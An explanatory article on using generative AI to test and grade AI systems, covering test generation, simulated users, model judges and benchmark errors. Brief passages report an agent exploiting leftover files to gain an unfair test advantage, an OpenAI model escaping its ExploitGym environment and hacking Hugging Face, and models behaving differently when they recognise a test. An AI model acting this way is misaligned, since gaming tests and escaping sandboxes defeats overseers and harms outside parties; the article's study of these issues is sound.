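# Using Generative AI to Govern, Test and Improve AI Models

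## What does it mean to test AI with AI?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request. The best-known kind is the language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. This training enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are products built on language models. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a machine on which to run code.

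Developers and standards bodies now want language models to help check other AI systems. This covers three activities that people often confuse. AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and procedures that governments and companies use to decide what an AI system may do and who is responsible for it. Model testing means gathering evidence about how a system behaves. Quality improvement means changing the system so that it behaves better.

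A hospital might want a language model to turn doctors' reports into plain summaries for patients. Governance means setting rules, such as that no summary may leave out an allergy and that a named physician must approve the release. Testing means giving the model 500 reports and counting the allergies missing from its summaries. Quality improvement means rewriting the model's instructions until that count falls. Testing alone doesn't fix the model, and someone still has to decide how many missing allergies are too many.

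### From requirement to repair

The model under test is the AI model, or the application built on it, whose behaviour testers examine. The testing toolchain is the set of linked programs that choose and run tests, then grade and report the results. Testers can use a language model at every step.

Testing starts with a requirement specific enough to check. "The summaries should be accurate" is too vague, but an evaluator can test whether "every allergy in the report appears in the summary." In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to write down exactly what they mean to measure and what they leave out before they run any test. A language model can help at this stage by reading a regulation or product specification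 and proposing a list of testable statements.

The next step is to write test cases, each of which pairs an input with a criterion for success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. Each case should be clear enough that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on it. The cases also have to include both inputs that call for a behavior and inputs that don't. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it included questions that call for a search (the weather) and questions that don't (who founded Apple), because a test with only the first kind rewards a system that searches for almost everything. A language model can draft hundreds of such cases, and can invent patient reports so that no real patient's data enters the test.

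Then the toolchain runs the cases. The same input can produce a different output each time, so testers repeat each case several times. The score depends on how they combine the attempts. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The lower number matters to a patient who depends on every summary. In tests of conversation, a second language model often plays the user. The toolchain should keep a full transcript of each run, including the model's actions and any written reasoning. It should also start every run from a clean state. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading files that recorded its earlier attempts.

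Grading turns each output into a verdict. The grader may be code, a reference answer, a person or another language model. Researchers call a language model in this role an "LLM-as-a-judge", or a model judge.

A failed case can point to a fault in the model or in the test, and someone has to find out which. Auditors of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical computing tasks, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it while the grader looked for it in one specific location, so an agent could fail even if it followed the instructions. People find such faults by reading transcripts. When there are too many to read, language models can scan them for cheating, refusals or misread instructions, though the International Network wants evaluators to check the scanners against human labels too.

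The report should give the result with its margin of error, the exact model version and the test settings. It should also be based on records from both the model under test and the model judge, so that an outsider can trace a verdict to the evidence behind it. Language models already draft such reports. In slides for a conference on automated testing, Menta (2026) showed one for a software release that listed a failed login service and a slower search function, and ended with "Deployment NOT recommended." Menta still left it to people to evaluate critical defects, accept risk and make the release decision.

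The last step is repair. Developers change the model's instructions, its training or the software around it, and a language model can propose the change. They then rerun both the cases that failed and the ones that passed, since a fix in one place often breaks something in another. Some published procedures cover testing but not repair. One is Recommendation F.748.77, a standard for assessing large AI models that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications) approved in December 2025. Its workflow runs from requirements through datasets and testing to analysis and possible publication, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*.

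### Why free text needs a grader

Checking a model's addition doesn't require a judge, because each sum has only one right answer. If the question is 17 + 25, one line of code can check whether the model answered 42.

A summary of a medical report is harder to check against a reference answer. Say the reference is "The patient is allergic to penicillin and should return in two weeks." The summary "Come back in a fortnight, and no penicillin because of your allergy" shares few words with it but tells the patient the same thing. "The patient is not allergic to penicillin and should return in two weeks" differs by one word and could kill someone. Exact comparison would reject both summaries. A score that counts shared words would do worse, because it would rate the dangerous summary above the harmless one. RAND, the American research institute, gives this weakness as a reason for turning to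 model judges, since traditional automatic scores fail on open-ended tasks and expert graders are slow and expensive.

Exact comparison can go wrong even with numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced their results exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive setup for the agent, the same model scored 95%. The 53-point increase came from changes to the test and the setup together, so it can't be attributed to the rounding rule alone.

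A model judge usually works from a rubric, a written set of criteria that an answer must meet for each score. Anthropic advises using code wherever it can do the job, a model judge where it can't, and people to check the judge. For the hospital, code could confirm that the output still includes the date of the next appointment, a model judge could decide whether the meaning is unchanged, and a physician could reread a sample. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting judges answer "Unknown" when they lack the information, which discourages them from making up a verdict.

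### How wrong is the grader?

Anyone who relies on a grader needs to know how often it errs, which requires comparing its judgments with ground truth. Ground truth is the label that testers treat as correct, usually because it comes from an expert, a computation or a known outcome. The label may still be wrong, since experts disagree with one another and change their minds. A calibration set is a collection of outputs that both people and the model judge have labelled.

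Suppose the hospital's calibration set holds 200 summaries, and physicians find a dangerous omission in 40 of them (the positive cases) and none in the other 160 (the negative cases). If the judge flags 36 of the 40 dangerous summaries, its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it labels correctly, is 90%. If it passes 144 of the 160 sound ones, its specificity, the share of negative cases it labels correctly, is also 90%. Even so, it wrongly flags 16 sound summaries, so nearly a third of its 52 flags are false, and counting its flags would put the rate of dangerous summaries at 26% instead of the true 20%.

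Which of the two errors matters more depends on the use. In the International Network's example, a firm that screens job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, or most about filtering out weak ones. Stating each time which outcome counts as positive also helps, because the two figures swap if "sound" becomes the positive case.

Reliability means giving the same verdict each time the same case is judged, while validity means measuring what one intends to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is reliable, because someone who steps on it five times sees the same number each time. But it isn't a valid measure of body weight, and repeated weighings won't reveal the error, so the scale has to be checked against a known weight.

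The faulty scale can still show that a person has lost 2 kg, because its error is the same before and after. Likewise, a model judge that is slightly too lenient can still show which of two versions of a system is better, provided it is equally lenient to both. But if the judge gives longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, and the new version writes longer answers, the comparison is unreliable too.

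Validity applies to the whole test as well as to the grader. A hospital could measure how readable its summaries are, which a program can score instantly, and report the result as their quality. The International Network warns that deciding to automate creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can readily score rather than what the evaluator cared about.

### The proposal and the basic objection

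On 10 July 2026, ITU held a workshop on AI benchmarking and AI-powered testing as part of its AI for Good summit in Geneva. One theme was testing in which AI carries out most of the steps. *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), published by RCC, a regional telecommunications body whose experts took part, lists these steps as analysing requirements, designing use cases, generating data, running tests and writing reports. It mentions generating test scripts automatically as a related line of work. ITU's study group on protocols and test specifications met the same month and began work on a framework for AI testing, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026). A working group at ETSI, a European standards body, has a similar programme, which ranges from generating tests to documenting results.

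The case for testing AI with AI rests largely on speed. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), participants at the previous year's summit observed that developers now update models weekly, so a certificate issued once a year is soon out of date. The same report compares the buyer of an AI system to a customer whose car dealer answers every question about speed, safety and running costs with "trust me". Buyers of a chatbot that handles insurance claims mostly get marketing prose, and cheaper testing could give them the independently measured figures that car buyers expect. A model judge can also apply one rubric to thousands of outputs, which no panel of physicians has time to do.

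The phrase "AI-powered testing" is ambiguous, though. A separate ETSI initiative distinguishes AI in test systems from the testing of AI models, and either can occur without the other. AI can write tests for an ordinary telephone network, where a call either connects or doesn't, and ordinary code can test an AI model's arithmetic. Menta's example was of the easier kind, since a program can check whether a login failed. Neither the RCC's list of steps nor ETSI's explicitly includes grading, which code usually handles in conventional software. When the model under test writes free text, grading is the hard part, and a language model's success at generating scripts for conventional software is weak evidence that it can grade such text.

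The basic objection, that the checker may share the faults of what it checks, is strongest here. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers sometimes use a model to test itself or a close relative. If 20 summaries in 100 contain a dangerous error, the judge with 90% sensitivity should let only two of them through. But 90% is an average over the errors in the calibration set. Suppose the judge and the model under test have both learned an outdated dose of some drug as the normal one. The judge's sensitivity to that error may be close to zero, in which case nearly every instance will pass. Repeating the check won't help, for the same reason it doesn't help with the scale. Repair can make matters worse, because as developers fix what the judge flags, the score rises and the remaining faults are increasingly ones the judge can't detect.

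But checking an answer is often easier than producing it. BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web, has questions designed to be hard to solve and easy to verify. A judge can also have information that the model under test lacked. If a physician has listed the facts that a summary must contain, the judge only has to look for them, and its own knowledge of doses matters much less. Human graders share blind spots too. The disagreement is therefore about how often, in a particular job, the judge errs on the same cases as the model it is grading.

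The proposal's backers accept part of the objection. According to ITU's summary, the Geneva workshop stressed the need for standards that make AI-enabled testing environments themselves reliable, measurable and trustworthy. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge. RAND reports that existing model judges are biased and depart from expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and considers this one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading.

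## Can a language model write good tests?

Testers are short of good test cases. In a 2025 pilot in Singapore, specialist firms tested 17 AI applications. Thirteen of the 17 participants named finding suitable test data as a major challenge, according to *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Language models can write many test cases, but a substantial share will be faulty, and the faults are hard to detect from the final score.

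### Four ways to generate a case

In one method, an expert decides what is worth testing and writes a case by hand, called a seed. The model then produces many variants of it with other people, places or details. But the variants can differ less than they seem to. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic with a diversity setting that controls how many of the tests are distinct scenarios. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four altered copies of each. If the copies mostly pass or fail together, the 50 tests provide little more information than ten would.

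When a second language model plays the customer, testers give it a persona, which is a short description of who the customer is, what they want and how they write. A simulated conversation can reveal problems that a single question can't, such as a chatbot that by the fifth message no longer takes into account that the traveller has a baby.

Testers can also change an input in a way that shouldn't change the answer, and compare the two outputs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. If a model labels a film review as positive, it should do the same after someone rewords the review. The testers don't need to know the right label, because two different labels can't both be right. But a model that gives the same wrong answer twice will pass.

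Finally, a program can search for inputs that make the system fail. It tries an input, scores how close the output came to a failure, and uses that score to choose the next input. Testers call this automated red teaming when the failures concern safety. A search can show that a failure exists and how much effort it takes to reach, but not how often ordinary users will run into it, because the program seeks out the worst inputs.

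### From one requirement to a set of cases

Suppose an airport's chatbot answers from a knowledge base, and one article in it reads: "Left luggage, Terminal 2. Open 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. $12 per bag per day." The requirement is that the chatbot gives the answer when the knowledge base contains it, and otherwise says it doesn't know. A staff member writes one seed question, "Where can I leave my suitcase until tonight?", and a language model drafts the rest. Some of the drafts might look like this:

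| Drafted question | Expected answer in the draft | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Can I drop off a bag at 5 a.m.? | No, the counter opens at 6 | Keep |
| What would two suitcases cost me for the day? (Persona: a father on a stopover who asks about lunch first) | $24 | Keep |
| Can I pay in euros? | Yes | Correct the label: the article doesn't mention currencies, so the chatbot should say it doesn't know |
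| Where can I leave my suitcase until this evening? | Terminal 2 | Reject as a new case: it repeats the seed |
| Is the counter open late? | Yes | Reject: two experts could disagree about whether 11 p.m. is late |
| Where can I pick up my suitcase? | Terminal 2 | Reject: the rewording changed the meaning, and an arriving passenger would want baggage reclaim |

Code can catch the near-copies. For the rest, a second model, preferably from another developer, gets the article and the question but not the expected answer, and writes its own answer. If the two answers differ, a person decides. That should catch the question about euros. It won't catch an item on which both models make the same mistake, so someone should also read a sample of the accepted cases. The filter shouldn't delete every item on which the models disagree, because that would remove hard questions along with the bad ones and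 make the test too easy.

Changi Airport in Singapore did something similar on a larger scale in 2025, as part of the same pilot. Its chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The testing firm Guardrails AI drew up customer personas with the airport's business staff, then used a language model and its own staff's ideas to generate questions those customers might ask. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports about 100 conversations per topic, run against a copy of the chatbot with a snapshot of the live knowledge base. Automated judges looked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals, and reviewers read a sample to check the judges. Another firm, PRISM Eval, ran an automated search with about 27,000 hostile prompts. Its tool measures the average number of steps it needs to draw out a bad answer,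 but the industry has no accepted threshold for that number.

In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), an airport executive says the simulations found "previously overlooked or under tested cases", but this is a customer's testimonial on a vendor's page, and neither the executive nor the case study gives a failure rate. The case study describes human review of the judges' verdicts but no step for rejecting bad conversations. Guardrails AI also used the same knowledge base to write the conversations and to check the answers for invented facts. If the knowledge base had the wrong opening hours for a shop, the chatbot could repeat them and still pass. The test's 100 conversations are enough to find common faults but can miss rare ones. A fault that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of them (0.99^100).

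### Do simulated customers behave like real ones?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They took 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent changes flights or handles shop orders for a simulated customer, and had 451 people play the customer. They then ran 31 user simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

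The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave all their details at once and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else, whereas a person would have objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and satisfaction ratings, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

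The choice of simulator also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. Switching between two versions of Claude Sonnet changed the agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two rounds of testing could easily mistake that difference for a change in the agent.

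Testers can check a simulator before relying on it, but existing checks can miss problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated customers were altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but three existing sets of checks all failed to detect it.

These results matter more for pass rates than for individual findings. If a simulated traveller gets AskMax to invent a shuttle bus, the airport has a real fault to fix, even if the traveller was unrealistic. But a 95% pass rate with polite, well-organised simulated travellers probably overstates how well AskMax would do with tired ones.

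### From written questions to generated scenarios

The best-known early attempt to have a model write tests was *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez and colleagues (2022). One part, published by Anthropic, contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 traits, such as a desire for power or wealth. A typical question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human review. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and a language model wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked.

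Researchers in a 2024 AI safety training programme later reviewed the test items and reported in *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* that some contained no question and some appeared more than ten times. A few had hints in their answer options, including one option marked "(CORRECT)". In two categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the whole answer key was reversed.

Claude 3 Haiku's results on the same trait also differed by an average of 23 percentage points between human-written and model-written questions. It chose the power-seeking answer 25% of the time on the human-written questions and 88% of the time on the model-written ones. An inverted answer key alone would turn 12% into 88%, so that gap may reflect wrong labels more than the model's behavior.

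The human-written questions were also an imperfect standard. A model judge gave them an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for the model-written ones, though this is one language model's rating of another's output. When the researchers regenerated the questions with a newer model, the average gap in answers fell to 2 or 3 points, but only after they steered the model towards the topics that people had written about. Without steering, it covered different topics. This is some of the most direct evidence available on how generated and human-written tests compare in coverage, but it doesn't settle which set covered the traits better.

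To address the problem, the researchers had a judge from a different model family score each new question. They removed those that scored below 7 but saved them in a file so that they could check for good questions removed by mistake.

Since then, developers have increasingly generated whole scenarios. Bloom takes a description of a behaviour, generates situations that might elicit it, simulates the user and the tools in each, and scores the transcripts. To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed ten models to behave oddly and ran 50 conversations with each, plus 50 with an uninstructed copy. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the uninstructed copy in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, the instructed model was told to promote itself, but the uninstructed copy promoted itself just as much.

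The result still depends on which model writes the scenarios and plays the user. Asked to write questions that test for political bias, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model tried, while GPT-5's were mostly neutral. In a test for one deliberately planted quirk, the altered and normal models' scores differed by about 1 point on a 10-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and by about 6 when the other models did. A low score can therefore mean that the behaviour is rare or that the tester was bad at provoking it. Unrealistic scenarios are also a problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a related tool, added measures to counter this and 70 new seed scenarios.

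### How many generated items are faulty?

*DisastQA* (2026), a set of questions on disaster management, reports the faults people found when they corrected a language model's drafts. Factual errors appeared in 15–20% of the drafts, and 10–15% were ambiguous. In about 25% of the multiple-choice drafts, the wrong options were too weak, which lets a model find the answer by elimination. A draft can have several faults, so these percentages can't be added together. For the open-ended questions, people rewrote 80–100% of the reference answers.

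Human correction helps, but it doesn't remove every error. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, found that fewer than half of the sampled items in one set, MultiWikiQA-IS, were acceptable. Another set, generated by a language model and then verified and corrected by people, did much better but still contained errors.

*BenchMarker* (2026) compared twelve multiple-choice benchmarks by origin. Questions that teachers wrote for student exams had fewer writing flaws than those written automatically or by crowd workers. The best of the other sets came from experts working with language models. But many of the exam questions were already online as study aids, so a model may have memorised them. Removing the questions with writing flaws changed the models' ranking more than removing questions at random did.

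BenchMarker's flaw detector is itself a language model and is not very accurate. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the detector scored 0.66 on benchmark questions and 0.39 on educational ones, on a scale where 1 means no missed flaws and no false alarms. The same review describes an attempt to repair flawed questions with models. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the repairs introduced new flaws into 56–68% of the revised questions. These figures also came from an automatic detector, so they are rough, but they are evidence against relying on automatic repair without a human check.

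Metamorphic tests have labels too, because each assumes that the change to the input doesn't affect the right answer. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports 561,267 test runs on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in which the models failed 18% on average. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that when researchers read 937 of the failures, about 62% were real. The rest were false alarms, for instance because the change had altered the meaning or the program had failed to recognise two answers as equivalent. If that sample is typical, the real failure rate is nearer 11%. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the change and the task, so testers can drop the kinds of change that cause the most.

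Rerunning the tests doesn't identify the false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten repeats. The three models it tested are old, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current ones. But the false alarms come largely from the ambiguity of language, which newer models won't remove.

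### Does a model write tests that suit itself?

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test of 200 texts per language pair, mainly for languages with little text online, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text, and the researchers ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 3. They measured self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means the model ranks better on its own test.

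In tests of translation into English, the bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude when an independent program did the grading. When each model graded the test it had written, the bias was −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55 respectively, and each model ranked itself first. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from the grading, while most of GPT's came from the test itself.

The bias probably comes from repetitive writing. All three models used a less varied vocabulary than human authors, and 22% of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same phrases. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply the translation at the same time, apparently because they avoided sentences they couldn't translate. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

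This evidence is narrow. All three models translate almost perfectly in widely used languages, which makes any bias there hard to measure, though Xu and colleagues also found bias on open-ended chatbot questions. They checked whether each model's tests favour that model, but not whether they favour other models from the same developer, so it remains unclear whether tests written by one GPT model favour the next one. Evaluators can easily guard against this bias by having models from several developers write the tests and checking whether the ranking depends on which model wrote them.

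### Items that can't be solved or have the wrong label

A test item is useful only if a capable model can pass it and an incapable one will probably fail. Every model fails an unsolvable item, and a model can fail a mislabelled item by answering correctly or pass it by answering wrongly. On a yes-or-no test with 10% of its labels wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and any model that scores higher has reproduced some of the test's mistakes.

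*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures whether AI agents can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The best model solved 157 of 898 tasks, or 17%. The vulnerabilities come from real software, where some flaws can crash a program but never give an attacker control of it, and the researchers don't have a reference solution for every task. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, they estimated by email that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the usual security defences switched off, which would leave 30–40% that can't be exploited in the intended way.

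So a perfect agent would score 60–70%, and the best model solved 25–29% of the solvable tasks. The impossible tasks don't change the models' ranking, since every honest agent scores zero on them, but they do shrink the gaps between models. The runner-up solved 120 tasks, so it is 4 points behind on the full set and 6 or 7 points behind on the solvable tasks. For a dangerous ability like this one, a score that is too low is also falsely reassuring. A company that planned to tighten security once a model reached 65% might never see that score.

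Impossible tasks also reward cheating, because an agent can't pass them any other way. An OpenAI model was attempting ExploitGym when it broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* suggests that the model may have been stuck on an impossible task, which would make the attempt to cheat less surprising but wouldn't excuse it.

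Tests that weren't generated by a model can have bad items too. SWE-Bench Pro consists of 731 programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all tasks), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so any broken tasks the filter missed would add to the total. In one case, the instructions showed a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two.

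The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a third of the broken ones must be passable. Some have tests lax enough to accept an incomplete solution, and on others a model may have guessed the unstated requirement. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so knowing how many there are isn't enough to correct for them.

Wrong labels also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors from well-known question sets into later benchmarks built on them, sometimes across many generated variants. The same will happen to a hospital or an airport that expands its own seeds. If a staff member writes the wrong closing time into one seed and a model turns it into a hundred cases, a chatbot that gives the correct time will fail all of them. A second expert can check the seed in a minute before the model expands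 it.

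## How well do model judges match human judgement?

A model judge grades answers to test cases. It receives the question, the answer and usually a rubric, and returns a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Many instructions also require written reasoning before the verdict. For the hospital's patient summaries, the instruction might be to list every allergy in the doctor's report, look for each one in the summary, and answer "fail" if any is missing.

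Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the method and described its basic forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for instance from 1 to 10. Testers can give the judge a rubric or a reference answer in either form. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgements as the number of systems grows, since six systems make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading avoids this problem, but it can miss small differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to change more than pairwise results when testers replace the judge model.

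A reference answer helps most where the judge might get the question wrong itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 judgements it accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own, but seeing a wrong solution misled it. The failures fell to 6 when the researchers told it to solve each question before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the question separately and then gave it its own solution as a reference.

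### The first comparison with people

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 grades answers as people do. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and collected answers from six chatbots. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 and a person picked the same winner 85% of the time, while two people did so 81% of the time. This result is the source of the common claim that a model judge agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

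Both figures exclude the close calls, which are ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places. Zheng and colleagues counted those cases as ties too. The 85% therefore covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. With all votes included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and to 63% between people, so GPT-4 still comes out slightly ahead.

Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better, so a high agreement rate can just mean that the pairs were easy to judge.

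In "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", people who disagreed with GPT-4 about which of two answers was better were shown its judgment. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had probably made a mistake and others may have deferred to a confident explanation, but the study can't separate the two.

### Agreement beyond chance

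Two people who graded answers by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that discounts this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If three labels are equally common, chance agreement is 33%, so the 66% agreement between GPT-4 and people gives a kappa of about 0.49, and the 63% agreement between people gives about 0.45.

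Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose a physician and a model judge each flag 10 of 100 summaries, but never the same one. They agree on the 80 summaries that both passed, so their raw agreement is 80% even though the judge found none of the physician's problem cases. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

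But kappa can also be low when the ratings agree closely. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a criterion on which the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Kappa was again −0.11, because nearly all the ratings were the same. For rare faults, it is better to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity as well.

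### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of answer pairs, collecting about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench has the human votes described above, including ties. Each pair in *JudgeBench* (2024) has one objectively correct answer, and RewardBench labels one answer in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected". The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so the study's figures may understate what some of them can do.

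| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Range of all 21 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Norman and colleagues find that raw agreement makes model judges look far better than they are. On MT-Bench, it exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points, which they attribute to chance agreement. Chance seems to explain only about half of the gap. Their raw agreement leaves out ties, while their kappa treats "tie" as a third label, so the two figures describe different cases.

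Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement with human judges is 0.849, but its reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.51. The raw figure excludes ties, while the kappa includes them. If the three labels were equally common, correcting for chance alone would give a kappa of 0.77. Under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4. So roughly 18 points of the difference between 0.849 and 0.51 come from including ties, and 16 from correcting for chance.

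On JudgeBench, chance explains most of the gap for the weaker judges. GPT-4o agreed with the correct label 66.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Correcting for chance gives 0.33, close to the reported 0.31.

On MT-Bench, model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, with a kappa near 0.5 compared with about 0.45 between people. Because the human labels are so noisy, a better judge has little room to score higher. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa on MT-Bench stayed between 0.45 and 0.46, while on JudgeBench it rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61. The best judges have become much better at recognising correct answers. A GPT-4o judge scored about 57% in JudgeBench's original tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% in 2026. The setups differ somewhat, but this explains only part of the rise, since GPT-4o itself scored 67% in the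 later study.

The judges' ranking changed sharply between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Many of these shifts mean little, because the judges in fifth and fourteenth place on MT-Bench are less than 0.03 apart. But Llama's fall reflects a real difference, since it matched people's preferences on MT-Bench about as well as GPT-5.4 did but was much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones on JudgeBench. A hospital that chose its judge by MT-Bench could easily pick one that recognises which summaries people will like but often fails to notice when a summary is false.

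### Repeatable and still biased

Model judges can favour an answer because of the order in which the answers appear. This position bias makes their verdicts a less reliable measure of quality. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by generating two similar answers to each question with the same model and then swapping their order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. An early Claude model kept its verdict in only 24%.

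Norman and colleagues found that a judge whose verdicts are almost perfectly repeatable can still be influenced by the order of the answers. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Rerunning the same order changed almost nothing, so the order of the answers must have caused nearly all of these changes. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, swapping changed only about 2% of verdicts on JudgeBench. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

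Length bias seems to have shrunk. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained lists by repeating the list items in other words. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude rated the padded answer as better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Norman and colleagues used a different measure and found very little length bias (below 0.011) in all 21 judges. They used only one instruction and one way of measuring length, so the bias could return with a different rubric.

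### How often does a verdict flip?

Some judges change their verdict even when the input stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The median rate per question was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on eight questions per judge and reached 56% on the worst.

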